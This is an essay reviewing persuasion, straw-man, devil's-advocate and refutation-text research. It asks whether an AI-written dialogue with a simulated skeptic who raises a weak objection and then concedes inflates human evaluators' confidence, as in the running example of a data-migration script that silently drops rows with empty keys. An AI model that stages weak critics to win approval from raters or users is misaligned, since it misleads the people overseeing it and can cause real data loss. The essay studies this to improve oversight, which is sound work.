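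Zakary Tormala and Petty had already studied people who argue against a message and keep their original opinion. In their 2002 experiments, participants argued against a message that contradicted their views. Some believed its reasons were compelling and others believed they were weak and specious, though everyone in the first experiment read the same text. Only those who believed they had resisted compelling reasons became more certain of their original opinion. A second experiment, using messages that differed in strength, had the same result. The researchers later found that resisting an expert also raised certainty, while resisting someone with little expertise had no effect.

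*Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion* (2023) repeated and extended the experiment. It began with 241 students who favored drug testing for welfare recipients. All read the same three arguments against testing, including that drug use is no more common among people on welfare than among others. The researchers told half the students that these were the strongest arguments against testing, and the other half that they were the weakest. The students then wrote down their thoughts and received a fake computer analysis, which gave everyone a score of 9 out of 10, either for refuting the message or for supporting their own opinion.

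Among students who thought they had refuted the message, average certainty on a nine-point scale was 7.00 if they believed the reasons were the strongest and 6.12 if they believed they were the weakest. Among those who thought they had supported their own opinion, the averages were 6.53 and 6.66, and the difference was not significant. A second experiment, with 287 people and a different topic, gave a similar result.

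The students' certainty depended on what they had been told about where the arguments came from. Refuting arguments against an opinion gives someone good grounds to be surer of it if those arguments are the strongest ones, but almost none if they are the weakest. The students therefore reasoned sensibly from what they were told, but at least one group was told something false.

A dialogue can mislead readers about the strength of a skeptic's question without explicitly misdescribing it. If the skeptic argues energetically, or if the author introduces the skeptic as a database expert, readers may assume that the question about column names is the strongest one available. If they see that the question is easy, the skeptic's defeat should impress them less.

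This also helps explain why a weak argument can backfire in the Stick Contest but have no effect on certainty in Tormala and Petty's experiments. In the contest, weak evidence backfired among participants who expected each side to show its strongest stick. Tormala and Petty's participants knew in advance that the arguments were supposed to be weak, so they had no reason to think these were the best the other side could offer. A weak critic is most likely to mislead readers who believe it is giving its strongest objections.

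*Meta Cognition and Resistance to Political Persuasion* used a panel survey from the 2012 US election, in which the same people answered questions more than once. People who resisted attacks on their preferred candidate became more certain of their choice. Voters can't be assigned at random to resist an attack, so the survey is weaker evidence about causes than the laboratory experiments are.

### Watching someone else fail

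In the experiments on counterarguing, people produced their own objections and became more certain when those objections failed. In a dialogue, a skeptic raises the objections for the reader. Watching the skeptic fail might also make readers more certain, but this is a conjecture.

The framing experiments support part of this. Participants became more certain when they learned that somebody else had considered the negative points, so people give some credit to a search for drawbacks that they did not make themselves. Human Factors International suggests that readers of a one-sided message know they still have to think of the drawbacks, while readers of a two-sided message feel that someone has done it for them. A skeptic in a dialogue also appears to think of the drawbacks for readers, and does so where they can see it.

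The skeptic's concession might add to the effect. *Consumer Conviction and Commitment* reports that people become more certain when they learn that others reached the same conclusion, especially if the others reached it in the same way. A reader who shared the skeptic's doubt about column names and finds the reply convincing then sees the skeptic agree for the same reason. The skeptic's agreement is not evidence, though, because the AI system wrote it.

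But watching a skeptic run out of objections probably has a weaker effect than trying and failing to think of one yourself. The same review describes an experiment by Wu and Shaffer (1987) in which people chose between two brands of peanut butter. Those who had tasted them were more confident of their preference than those who had only inspected the packaging. A reader can also dismiss a skeptic's failure by thinking of a better question, which someone who has just tried and failed to think of one can't do. And in Sasaki and Inaba's diet experiment, a persuaded companion did not produce significantly more attitude change than no companion, though they measured attitudes, not certainty.

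A direct test would compare people who read a dialogue, people who read a plain explanation, and people who search for faults themselves. If the dialogue readers became as certain as the people who searched, but accepted more wrong answers, the dialogue would have given them the confidence that comes from checking without the accuracy.

### Meeting the strong objection later

Suppose a colleague asks about the empty keys the next day, when the engineer hasn't yet run the script and can still avoid the mistake. Research on *inoculation* suggests that the AI-generated dialogue could make the engineer harder to convince.

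The psychologist William McGuire proposed that weakened arguments against a belief could protect it, by analogy with vaccines, which expose the body to a weakened virus so that it can resist the real one later. In 1961 he and Demetrios Papageorgis tested this with opinions that hardly anyone disputes, such as the value of brushing one's teeth after every meal. Some participants read arguments for an opinion, while others read arguments against it together with refutations. When both groups later faced a full attack on the opinion, those who had read the refutations held on to it better.

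*Testing Mechanisms and Effects of Inoculation* (2022) explains that McGuire developed the idea of inoculation from work on two-sided messages. An inoculation message usually raises objections and refutes them. It may also warn people that an attack is coming, although inoculation can work without a warning. In a 2010 meta-analysis of 54 cases, John Banas and Stephen Rains found that inoculation protected opinions better than supportive messages or no message at all.

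Banas and Rains also found that people resisted an attack about equally well whether or not it used the arguments the earlier message had refuted. This helps people defend true beliefs, since nobody can foresee every attack, but it is a problem for the engineer. After reading a dialogue that refuted an objection about column names, the engineer may be more resistant to an objection about empty keys, which the dialogue never mentioned. The simulated critic has the role of the weakened virus. If inoculation works by making people more confident or more ready to argue back, it would protect a false belief as readily as a true one.

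This protection probably fails when an objection can be checked quickly. In inoculation experiments the attack is usually a persuasive message, which people can resist by doubting its claims. But the engineer's colleague can run a query and show several hundred rows with empty keys, which would probably convince the engineer despite any earlier persuasion. The danger is greater when the strong objection takes days to check or depends on judgment, because an engineer who has seen one objection fail may decide that another isn't worth the time.

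The effect may also depend on whether the engineer has mixed feelings about the script. Clarkson, Tormala and Rucker (2008), in *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty*, proposed that certainty amplifies an attitude's existing effect. In their experiments, greater certainty made people with a clearly positive or negative attitude harder to persuade, but people with mixed attitudes easier to persuade. A dialogue that ends with the skeptic conceding tends to leave readers clearly in favor. Unanswered objections would be more likely to leave them with mixed feelings, and so more willing to listen to the colleague.

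The colleague might do better by also using a two-sided message. In *Two-Sided Messages Promote Openness for a Variety of Deeply Entrenched Attitudes*, Xu and Petty (2022) found across three studies with a total of 963 participants that messages acknowledging both sides can make people with strong attitudes more open to the opposing view. The colleague could first agree that the script handles column names correctly, then bring up the keys. The same approach could help an AI system win over an evaluator who firmly disbelieves a false answer.

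### Attitudes and answers that can be wrong

Most of these experiments asked people for their opinions of a product or a policy. Liking a product is not a factual error, so the researchers could not count false acceptances. They also could not tell whether the rise in certainty was excessive, because there is no standard for how certain someone should be about liking a product.

The effects could be weaker for the engineer. A lost customer database matters more to the engineer than a fictional toothpaste matters to a student, and people read more carefully when a subject affects them. O'Keefe's 2002 paper describes many experiments in which careful readers responded more strongly to the difference between good and bad arguments. A careful engineer would probably have noticed if the first speaker had given a foolish reply about column names. But the reply in the migration dialogue is correct,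 and the engineer could study every line without learning that some rows have no key.

Knowledge of databases would help more than careful reading, since an expert might think of empty keys without prompting. The framing experiments also suggest that experts rely less on the appearance of balance. But developers can't always count on expert evaluators, because people often ask AI systems questions whose answers they don't know how to check.

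## Straw man experiments

An author can also make an opposing view easier to answer by misstating it, which is called a *straw man*. Philosophers have classified the ways of doing this, and since 2009 psychologists and linguists have tested how audiences respond. Both kinds of research are relevant to simulated critics, because an AI system that writes its own opponent has even more freedom to weaken the opposing view than someone who misquotes a real opponent.

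### Straw, weak, hollow and iron men

The philosophers Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin distinguished two kinds of straw man in *Two Forms of the Straw Man* (2006). Aikin and John Casey later added to the list, and their *Don’t Feed The Trolls* (2014) has an example of each kind.

In a textbook straw man, the arguer distorts what the opponent said. For example, Philo suggests that a philosophers' association change its expensive and stressful system of job interviews. Sophia replies that abandoning the system completely would hardly be desirable, though Philo proposed only changing it.

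In a *weak man* argument, the arguer picks the weakest of the opponent's real arguments, defeats it without needing to distort it, and treats the whole position as defeated. For example, Serenity gives several reasons for buying local food, including that it helps local farmers. Archer replies, perhaps correctly, that it saves hardly any fuel, and on that basis calls the whole movement ludicrous.

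An arguer makes a *hollow man* by inventing a silly position and attributing it to an opponent described too vaguely for anyone to object, often with the words "some say".

An *iron man* is an opposing view that someone has made stronger than it was. In a 2012 television interview, the Republican politician Eric Cantor denied that Ronald Reagan had ever raised taxes. A blogger defended him by arguing that Reagan had cut taxes overall. That claim is much easier to defend, but Cantor had not made it, and the substitution made the interviewer look ignorant even though she had her facts right.

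Aikin and Casey don't think straw, weak or hollow men are always unfair. Logic textbooks contain many invented arguments that few sensible people would make, because students need practice. Someone may also answer the worst argument in circulation just to get it out of the way. Aikin and Casey consider these tactics fallacies when the arguer uses them to close the discussion too early and to make the other side look unworthy of a hearing.

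Pragma-dialectics, the school from which O'Keefe took his rules for good argument, has a stricter test. Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst's *standpoint rule* forbids attacks on a standpoint "that has not actually been put forward by the other party". *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success* (Younis, 2026) explains that people who break this rule talk at cross-purposes and so can't resolve their original disagreement.

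### Which kind is a simulated critic?

The standpoint rule assumes that there is another party. In the migration dialogue there isn't one, and the first speaker obeys the rule to the letter: the skeptic asks about a misspelled column, and the first speaker answers that very question. Any distortion lies in what the AI system gave the skeptic to say. To find it, a reader has to compare the skeptic with a competent reviewer who never appears. On that basis, all four kinds are possible:

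| Kind | What the skeptic might ask about the migration script |
|---|---|
| Straw man | A garbled version of the serious question, such as whether the script drops customers who have no phone number. The first speaker truthfully says no. |
| Weak man | Whether a column name is misspelled. The risk is real but minor, and the reply seems to dispose of every other risk too. |
| Hollow man | Whether copying the records will wear out the originals, which no engineer would ask. |
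| Iron man | What happens to rows with an empty key, when the engineer had only a vague feeling that some customers might go missing. |

The last of these would have saved the data. Building an iron man can waste time on a view that doesn't deserve it, but an evaluator who wants to catch errors should usually prefer a critic that is too strong to one that is too weak.

Some definitions of the straw man fallacy include attacks on an invented opponent. Oswald and Lewiński, in *Pragmatics, cognitive heuristics and the straw man fallacy*, list attacks on a fictitious opponent among the forms of misrepresentation. A definition by the psychologist George Bizer and colleagues, quoted in *Fallacies and biases* (Seremeta, Flecken and Andone, 2024), covers the views of a "specific or hypothetical opponent". Oswald and Lewiński add that when a speaker claims that "people out there" hold some view, it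 is crucial to ask who these people are. The system made up the skeptic, so nobody holds the skeptic's view of the migration script.

On the other hand, authors have to guess what absent readers will object to, and a dialogue is an old and transparent way to present those guesses. The skeptic also isn't a hollow man, which is a foolish view presented as somebody's actual opinion. The question about column names isn't silly, and hardly any reader would believe that the skeptic is a real database engineer.

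The defense works until the skeptic's last line, when the skeptic agrees that the answer about column names settles the matter. If the skeptic had replied that the columns were fine but nobody had yet looked at the rows, the dialogue would have been a fair treatment of a small question. The concession makes it a weak man by Aikin and Casey's test because it closes the discussion too early. It also relies on a habit from ordinary conversation, where listeners tend to assume that if someone answers one objection and stops, that objection was the most serious one.

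The AI system need not have intended any of this. Oswald and Lewiński point out that an audience processes a fallacy the same way whatever the speaker intends.

### Galileo's Simplicio

Most simulated critics are harder to classify than the one in the migration dialogue. One of these is Simplicio, the most famous simulated critic, from Galileo's *Dialogue Concerning the Two Chief World Systems*, in which three men spend four days discussing whether the Earth moves. Simplicio defends Aristotle and Ptolemy, who believed the Earth stood still at the center of the universe. Salviati argues for Copernicus, who believed it circled the Sun. Sagredo, an intelligent layman, mostly sides with Salviati. Galileo presented the name Simplicio as a tribute to Simplicius, an ancient commentator on Aristotle, but Italian readers could also hear "simpleton" in it.

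Aristotelians really held the opinions Galileo gave Simplicio, and in places Galileo made the case against a moving Earth stronger than Simplicio could have made it alone. Salviati, rather than Simplicio, brings up the argument that if the Earth turned toward the east, a cannonball fired west should land farther from the gun than one fired east.

The title of Galileo's *Dialogue Concerning the Two Chief World Systems* already sets up a weak man, because it mentions only two systems. By 1632 many astronomers preferred a third, Tycho Brahe's, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles a motionless Earth. The telescope had shown that Venus goes through a full set of phases, like the Moon, which refuted Ptolemy but fitted Tycho's system as well as Copernicus's. None of Galileo's characters defends Tycho's system. A reader who watches Simplicio lose therefore has good reason to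 give up Ptolemy's system but much less reason to believe that the Earth moves.

Salviati's favorite proof that the Earth moves was also wrong. He argued that the motion causes the tides by making the seas slosh about, and he dismissed Kepler's correct suggestion that the Moon causes them. Simplicio's last reply was that God could have produced the tides in some other way, an argument Pope Urban VIII was fond of. The pope was reportedly furious that Galileo had given it to the character who loses the debate, and the Inquisition tried Galileo the following year.

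A weak critic makes a dialogue poor evidence for its conclusion but doesn't make the conclusion false, and Galileo was right that the Earth moves. His learned readers could also see what Simplicio had left out by reading a book by a real Aristotelian or a follower of Tycho, a protection that the engineer lacks.

### How straw men affect onlookers

According to Stevens (2021), in *Fooling the Victim*, the received view is that arguers use straw men to fool an audience, not the person whose argument they distort. Readers of an AI-written dialogue are in the same position as that audience, as were the participants in the main experiments, who read what two people had said and then judged one or both of them.

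Bizer, Shirel Kozak and Leigh Ann Holterman published one of the earliest of these studies, *The Persuasiveness of the Straw Man Rhetorical Technique*, in 2009. As Younis summarizes it, participants read statements by two fictitious political candidates and said which they preferred. For some participants, one candidate's statement contained a straw man. The researchers also varied how much the election mattered to participants by telling them it was in either their own state or a distant one.

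The straw man made no difference over the whole sample. It helped the candidate who used it when the election was far from where participants lived, but had no effect when the election was nearby. People who like to make up their minds quickly were also more susceptible to it. Bizer and colleagues concluded that a straw man is more persuasive when people aren't inclined to read carefully.

The engineer is like a voter in the candidate's own state, because they will have to answer for any missing customers. The raters whom developers pay to judge chatbot answers are more like voters in the distant state. They may read many answers in a day, and they usually face no consequences if a script they approved loses data. If Bizer's result carries over, weak critics would work better on these raters, whose judgments shape the system, than on the users who depend on it.

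Linguists at Swiss universities have studied the wording of straw men. Schumann, Zufferey and Oswald (2019), in *What makes a straw man acceptable?*, gave French speakers short dialogues between Barbara and Alexandre. In one, Barbara says that young parents need more support because having a child is expensive. In the fair version, Alexandre replies that the family allowance should go up, since parents are under economic pressure. In the straw man version, he says it should go up, since "it is only about the money".

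Participants found a straw man more acceptable when it distorted Barbara's reason than when it distorted her conclusion. They also found it more acceptable when it exaggerated something she had said outright, for example by turning "a lot of financial charges" into "financial ruin", than when it exaggerated something she had only implied. It was less acceptable when Alexandre introduced it with *puisque*, a French word for "since" used to attribute what follows to the other speaker. The researchers suggest that seeing *puisque* alerts readers that Barbara may not have said what is being attributed to her.

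In 2021 the group published a follow-up that tested *puisque* and three similar words on 162 participants. In the tests of all four words, participants agreed with Alexandre less when he used a straw man, by about 0.7 to 1.0 points on a six-point scale. *Puisque* again lowered agreement, but for fair replies as well as straw men. The word seems to have made readers warier of everything Alexandre said, without making them better at telling a fair reply from an unfair one.

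In two of the four experiments, the straw man also slightly reduced support for Barbara, by around 0.2 points, although her words were the same in every version. So an onlooker who reads a view and then a caricature of it may think slightly less of the view.

Most of Alexandre's loss may be simply because "It is only about the money" is less plausible than "parents are under economic pressure". Readers could have disagreed with it without noticing any distortion. *Do People Perceive the Disagreement in Straw Man Fallacies?* (Schumann, 2022) came closer to measuring what readers notice by asking 75 people how far Alexandre seemed to agree with Barbara's reason. The average was 4.65 out of 6 for fair replies and 4.04 for straw men, so readers did sense more conflict when the reply was a straw man, but on average they still saw Alexandre as more or less on Barbara's side.

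Younis removed the problem of plausibility by keeping the speaker's own argument the same. He ran three preregistered experiments, each with 200 people. In every dialogue, Speaker A gives two reasons for donating to one charity, and Speaker B gives one reason for donating to another. Before giving that reason, B restates A's position accurately, misrepresents it, or doesn't restate it. Participants read six dialogues and rated B's trustworthiness in the first experiment, how reasonable B's response was in the second, and how persuasive the speakers were in the third.

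| Effect of misrepresentation, on seven-point scales | Compared with an accurate restatement | Compared with no restatement |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | −0.39 | −0.35 |
| Reasonableness | −0.74 | −0.67 |
| Persuasiveness | −0.15 (not significant) | +0.03 (not significant) |

Participants in the third experiment also said which charity they would choose for a $1,000 donation, and misrepresentation didn't significantly affect that choice either. The persuasion result doesn't rule out small effects. Given the standard error of 0.12, the true difference between misrepresenting A and not restating it could be anything from a loss of about 0.2 points to a gain of almost 0.3.

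Younis had expected misrepresentation to make B less persuasive. He explains the result by saying that people can separate how fairly someone argues from how good that person's reasons are. B's unfairness to A did not weaken B's reason for choosing the second charity. Separating the two makes sense when the reason can stand by itself, as it can in a choice between charities. But in the migration dialogue, the conclusion that no data will be lost depends on there being no better objection, so unfairness to the other side also undermines the conclusion.

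An accurate restatement raised B's trustworthiness by only 0.04 points over no restatement, which was not significant. B didn't go on to rebut A's reasons, and Younis notes that earlier studies found messages that do so more credible. Still, a system trained on ratings like these would be penalized for noticeably misrepresenting an opponent and would gain little by being fair.

### No original to compare

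Participants in these experiments could catch a distortion because they had the opponent's own words. Barbara speaks before Alexandre, and Speaker A before Speaker B. Before the main experiments, Younis showed both speakers' texts to 81 other people and asked how accurately B had represented A. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant "undecided", they rated the misrepresentations 2.54 and the accurate restatements 4.88.

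In a dialogue with a simulated critic, the skeptic's objection first appears in the dialogue itself. The first speaker quotes it correctly and answers it directly, so an evaluator who checks the reply against the objection will find that they match. A real reviewer would have asked about empty keys, but that question is nowhere in the dialogue for the evaluator to compare. When Park and colleagues tested how well people find flaws in an AI's reasoning, participants caught far more contradictions than omissions. A weak simulated critic is an omission, whereas misrepresenting someone who has just spoken is rather like a contradiction, because it conflicts with something on the page.

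Even when people can see the original argument, they may not be able to explain what is wrong with a straw man of it. Seremeta and colleagues showed 20 left-leaning participants 30 political exchanges, 20 of which ended in a straw man. In one of these, the first speaker wants to do more for refugees fleeing war, and the second answers that the country can't let in "anyone and everyone" without background checks. Participants rated the quality of each argument from 1 to 10, and then an interviewer asked them to explain their ratings.

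The straw men scored 0.85 points lower than the fair replies, yet participants identified the distortion in fewer than half of them, even on a third reading with no time limit. The interviewer never asked directly about distortion, so some participants may have noticed it without saying so. The lower scores are also hard to interpret, since the fair replies were about other topics and may just have been better arguments. Politics affected the scores far more than fairness did. Replies from the left scored 3.66 points higher than replies from the right, although the researchers had told participants to ignore their own views.

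In an earlier memory task in the same study, participants saw each statement for about seven seconds and then answered a yes-or-no question about what the first speaker had said. They made more mistakes when the question used the distorted version. Some may have misremembered the distorted version as the original, but people who are unsure also tend to say yes, which would produce the same pattern.

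The evaluator's memory matters because the dialogue may misrepresent the evaluator's own view. Stevens argues that a straw man can also fool the person whose view it distorts, for instance if they have forgotten part of their reasoning. Suppose the engineer began with a vague but good worry that some customers might go missing. The skeptic in the dialogue also worries about missing data, but the worry turns out to be a weaker one about column names. The engineer could easily mistake this for a clearer statement of their own worry and feel that the system has dealt with it.

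A real person who hears their view distorted is likely to say "that isn't what I meant", which would warn an evaluator about the distortion. The simulated skeptic's concession removes this warning too, because the skeptic thanks the first speaker for a complete answer instead of protesting. The opponents in Schumann's and Younis's dialogues spoke only once, so they had no chance to protest, but they didn't endorse the distortion either.

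The loss of trust that Younis measured probably doesn't occur with AI-written dialogues, because it depends on readers seeing that someone has been unfair, and a reader who has never heard the better objection can't see that. Oswald and Lewiński think that fallacies are effective because people fail to recognize them. If so, a weak simulated critic should be more persuasive than an ordinary straw man. Nobody has tested this. Younis thought an unnoticed misrepresentation might help the speaker, but he didn't measure who had noticed because he worried that asking would change how people read the dialogues.

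Careful reading may also protect people less than Bizer's result implies, because the voters who cared about the election could compare both candidates' statements, while the engineer has only the dialogue.

A system could print a real reviewer's objections in full beside the dialogue so that readers could compare them. If a colleague had written "What about rows with no key?" and the skeptic then asked only about spelling, the engineer might notice the switch. Judging by Seremeta's participants, many engineers would still miss it, so the system should answer the colleague's question directly instead of having a character rephrase it.

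## Role-played dissent in groups and staged mistakes in teaching

The speakers in the straw man experiments seemed to mean what they said, but a reader of an AI-written dialogue who stops to think knows that nobody holds the skeptic's doubts. Researchers have studied staged disagreement in two other settings. Committees appoint a *devil's advocate*, a member who argues against a plan regardless of their own opinion. Teachers show students a conversation in which one speaker makes a common mistake and another corrects it. Devil's advocates have done worse than people who really disagree, while staged mistakes seem to help students learn.

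### An assigned objector and a sincere one

The Catholic Church created the office of devil's advocate in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that such role-playing could replace real disagreement and tested the idea in two experiments. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) gives a first-person account of both.

In the first experiment, people in groups of four sat behind partitions and discussed by computer how much to award an injured person for pain and suffering. Earlier tests had shown that everyone would favor a low award. The researchers had written in advance all the messages that participants thought were coming from the others. Two of the others appeared to agree with the participant. Depending on the condition, the third also agreed, argued for a high award out of apparent conviction, or argued for one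 because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate used identical arguments.

Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted how many were the participant's own rather than paraphrases of the case or of other people's comments, and noted which side each thought favored. In general, people who faced the sincere dissenter had the most thoughts of their own and weighed both sides. Those who faced the devil's advocate had more thoughts supporting their original position, which Nemeth calls *cognitive bolstering*.

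Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether the devil's advocate failed because nobody knew what the advocate really thought. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds. An accomplice typed the same objections in every condition, either as a sincere dissenter or as a devil's advocate assigned by the experimenter. In one devil's advocate condition the group knew that the advocate agreed with the objections, in another it knew that the advocate disagreed, and in a third it had no information about the advocate's view. Participants then proposed as many solutions as they could. Sincere dissent led to more solutions, and more creative ones, than any of the three kinds of devil's advocate, which did not differ from one another. Assigning the role therefore removed the benefit of dissent even when everyone knew that the advocate believed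 the objections.

The "sincere" dissenter in these experiments also read from a script and made the same arguments as the devil's advocate, so the difference came from what participants believed about the person speaking. A reader who knows that an AI system invented the skeptic is in the same position as participants who faced a devil's advocate. If the engineer already hopes that the migration script works, he or she may respond to the skeptic's question about column names by thinking of more reasons why it works, without looking for other faults.

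An AI system could try to avoid this by making its skeptic seem sincere, for instance by giving the skeptic a name and a career in database administration. Readers might then think more widely, but they would also be more likely to overrate the skeptic's objection and concession. Nemeth's dissenters never had to concede, so the experiments can't show which effect would be larger.

They also measured the thoughts and solutions people came up with, but not how often people accepted wrong answers. Someone who thinks of many solutions may still choose a bad one.

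### Compared with no critic

Nemeth mainly compared two kinds of objector. For an evaluator who would otherwise get a plain explanation, the relevant comparison is between a devil's advocate and no objector, and the older evidence on this is more favorable to the devil's advocate. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 research summary by Charles Schwenk, which found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, also report that past research found devil's advocacy better for group performance than relying on experts without any conflict.

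The two sets of findings are compatible, since a devil's advocate could be better than no dissenter and worse than a real one. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) tested both kinds of dissent in one experiment with 201 employees and managers. In some three-person groups, all members favored the same option, and in others, a member favored a different one. Some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement was better than a devil's advocate at preventing groups from favoring information that supported the option they already liked. Confidence was an important part of the explanation, which fits the findings that people who feel certain examine new information less carefully.

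Role-played dissent may still help where real disagreement exists. Greitemeyer, Schultz-Hardt and Frey studied *escalation of commitment*, the tendency to keep putting money into a losing course of action. Escalation fell when group members disagreed at the outset and the group also had a devil's advocate. Perhaps the assigned role made it easier for people with real doubts to voice them.

A simulated critic offers less than the devil's advocates in this research. A devil's advocate is supposed to attack the plan and is usually someone other than its author. The skeptic in the migration dialogue raises one question and then endorses the script.

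### Language models in the role

A language model can play devil's advocate without the social risk a person would face. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate*, used GPT-3.5 in this role. Their 350 participants worked in 120 small groups, predicting whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. A second AI model, RiskComp, gave a recommendation for each defendant. The researchers had trained it on a skewed sample, and it was wrong in a little under half of the cases the groups discussed.

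The devil's advocate opposed either RiskComp's recommendation or the group's initial majority, and it was either static or interactive. The static version posted three short criticisms at the start and nothing afterward, while the interactive version replied to group members during the discussion. Only the interactive advocate that opposed RiskComp significantly raised accuracy compared with groups that had no advocate, by 0.135 standard deviations (p = .047). For a yes-or-no prediction, that is at most about 7 percentage points, or roughly one extra correct answer for every two groups, each judging eight defendants. Because the researchers compared four designs with the same control group, a single result this close to the .05 threshold is weak evidence.

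None of the four designs significantly reduced the groups' reliance on RiskComp when it was wrong, the study's closest equivalent to false acceptance. The static advocate that opposed RiskComp may even have made groups follow RiskComp's correct recommendations more often (p = .062). This advocate is also the most like a skeptic in a finished dialogue, because it could not respond to what people said.

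Groups whose interactive advocate argued against RiskComp were the most accurate but rated their own performance lowest, at an average of 4.11 out of 5, compared with 4.42 for groups with the static version. Chiang and colleagues suspect that constant argument made people uncomfortable. If so, a critic can make people more accurate and less sure of themselves, whereas the concern about a weak simulated critic is that it would make them less accurate and more confident.

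This devil's advocate was a separate system from the one it criticized, but it was not an independent critic. Its instructions specified which side to oppose, so it would have objected to RiskComp's recommendations whether they were right or wrong. The fact that it objected was therefore not evidence of an error, and participants could learn only from the content of its objections. Some groups decided to ignore GPT-3.5 when it repeated itself.

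A critic that objects to everything can make people more reluctant to accept right answers as well as wrong ones. In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), a small experiment on sorting news articles into categories, participants worked alone with an AI model that gave a recommendation, analyzed the options, or played devil's advocate. According to the paper, the devil's advocate consistently reduced over-reliance (agreeing with the AI when it was wrong) but made participants more likely to reject the AI's correct judgments. This is the opposite of outcome C in the table of twenty answers, where dialogues made the evaluator more willing to accept any answer. The devil's advocate also did not state the AI's recommendation outright, so part of the drop in over-reliance may have come from withholding the wrong answer rather than from the challenge.

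Two later studies report clearer gains. *Conversing with a disagreeing LLM improves people's inaccurate predictions* bases the main finding, given in its title, on two experiments in which 807 adults made 4,564 predictions. The participants talked with the model live, so they could question it on any point.

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three to pick the best of three job candidates. Each member knew some facts that the others did not, and their separate information pointed to different candidates, so they could find the right one only by pooling what they knew. In some groups, a language model summarized the discussion, prompted quiet members and played devil's advocate when agreement came too quickly. With the model, 56.5% of groups unanimously chose the right candidate, compared with 32.6% without it.

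The model was not given the candidates' ratings, so it could not have raised the strongest objection itself and could only get the members to share facts they already had. That would help an engineer who had noticed the empty keys and forgotten them, but not one who had never seen them. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the devil's advocate from that of the summaries and prompts. The model made unanimous votes of any kind much more common, so some of the improvement may reflect more agreement rather than better judgment.

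How people feel about such a system is a poor guide to whether it helps them. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, placed one junior member with three seniors in each of 24 groups. Counterarguments from an AI system improved the atmosphere and people's satisfaction, but the study examined their experience rather than the quality of their decisions. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, had 879 participants work in groups to divide a real donation among charities. Having language models guide the discussion did not significantly improve consensus, yet participants preferred it. They also reported greater trust in the process in the same conditions where the models shifted money toward particular charities.

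*Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (Suh, Alperin and colleagues, 2025) proposes using language models as devil's advocates against AI explanations. Developers often use a language model to turn the technical output of an explanation tool, such as how much each factor contributed to a loan decision, into readable prose. Suh and colleagues worry that smooth prose hides the explanation's weaknesses. They cite an experiment with 306 people in which a conversational assistant led users to trust an AI system's loan predictions even when these were wrong.

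They offer seven strategies for prompting a model to challenge the explanation instead. In one, the model points out that two explanation tools disagree about which factor mattered most. In another, it describes a small change that would reverse the decision. Both challenges use information from outside the prose, as a critic of the migration script would if it could query the old database. The paper contains no experiment, and they concede that people may dislike being challenged this way. In earlier research they cite, users gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. Training a devil's advocate on such ratings would probably make it gentler.

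### Mistakes staged for teaching

Many students come to physics believing that a ball thrown upward keeps rising because the force of the throw is still pushing it, although gravity is the only significant force on the ball once it has left the hand. A lecture can explain the correct view without addressing the mistaken one.

Derek Muller and three colleagues tested whether videos should include such mistakes in *Saying the Wrong Thing* (2008). They assigned each of 364 first-year university students to one of four videos on Newton's first and second laws: a short plain exposition, a longer one with extra material, one in which a single speaker stated and refuted common misconceptions, and a dialogue in which a student voiced the misconceptions and a tutor helped correct them. Students who saw either video with misconceptions improved more between the first test and the second than students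 who saw the short plain exposition.

The single speaker's success is relevant to AI-written dialogues because it suggests that much of the benefit came from stating and correcting the mistake, and that a second character wasn't essential.

Muller has also said that plain expositions, which had no mistaken speaker, left students more confident in the wrong ideas they had started with. Students found these videos clear and easy to follow but hardly improved. They seem to have thought the lecture confirmed those ideas. Students who watched the videos with misconceptions found them more confusing, but had to put in more effort and learned more.

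A large body of research on *refutation texts*, which state a misconception and explain why it is wrong, supports the learning result. *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues, 2025) is a preregistered meta-analysis of 294 effect sizes from 71 articles, 18 of them unpublished. Refutation texts corrected misconceptions better than texts without a refutation, and none of the 26 study features examined changed the size of the advantage. Messages that answer objections had much less dependable effects in the persuasion experiments.

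### Why staged mistakes work better

Part of the contrast comes from the choice of comparison. Education researchers compare a staged mistake with no mistake, and when Schwenk made the equivalent comparison, the devil's advocate also did well. Three other differences are more relevant to AI-written dialogues.

Staged mistakes help when the audience makes the same mistake. A student who believes that a throw keeps pushing the ball after it leaves the hand hears the speaker express that view and then learns what is wrong with it. The engineer had no belief about column names for the exchange to correct. The system would be more useful if it asked what the engineer was worried about before writing the dialogue, then answered that worry in the engineer's own words. Even this would not uncover the empty keys if the engineer had never thought of them.

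In a physics lesson, the correction is also true. The teacher knows the answer and chooses mistakes that students are known to make, whereas an AI system may be wrong and may choose an objection because it is easy to answer. Studies of refutation texts test only corrections of real misconceptions, so they can't show how readily people would accept a false correction. A format that makes true corrections more convincing could do the same for false ones. If the skeptic in the migration dialogue had asked about empty keys, and the first speaker had falsely replied that the script keeps those rows, the engineer might have learned the false answer as thoroughly as physics students learn a true one.

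How much the audience has to think also matters, though taking part in a discussion doesn't guarantee that people think well. Nemeth's participants did take part, but they still bolstered their first opinion when they faced a devil's advocate. Muller's students only watched, but they had to work out why what they saw conflicted with what they believed.

People can move further toward an opposing view when an AI system argues it than when they argue it themselves. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) assigned most of their 527 American participants to argue with a chatbot, either for their own view on a political issue or against it. Those who defended their own view, while the chatbot argued the other side, moved further toward the other side immediately afterward (d = 0.20, a small effect).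 The study measured attitudes, not how accurately participants judged the issue. Participants who defended their own view also had to answer the opposing arguments themselves, whereas the first speaker in the migration dialogue does this for the reader.

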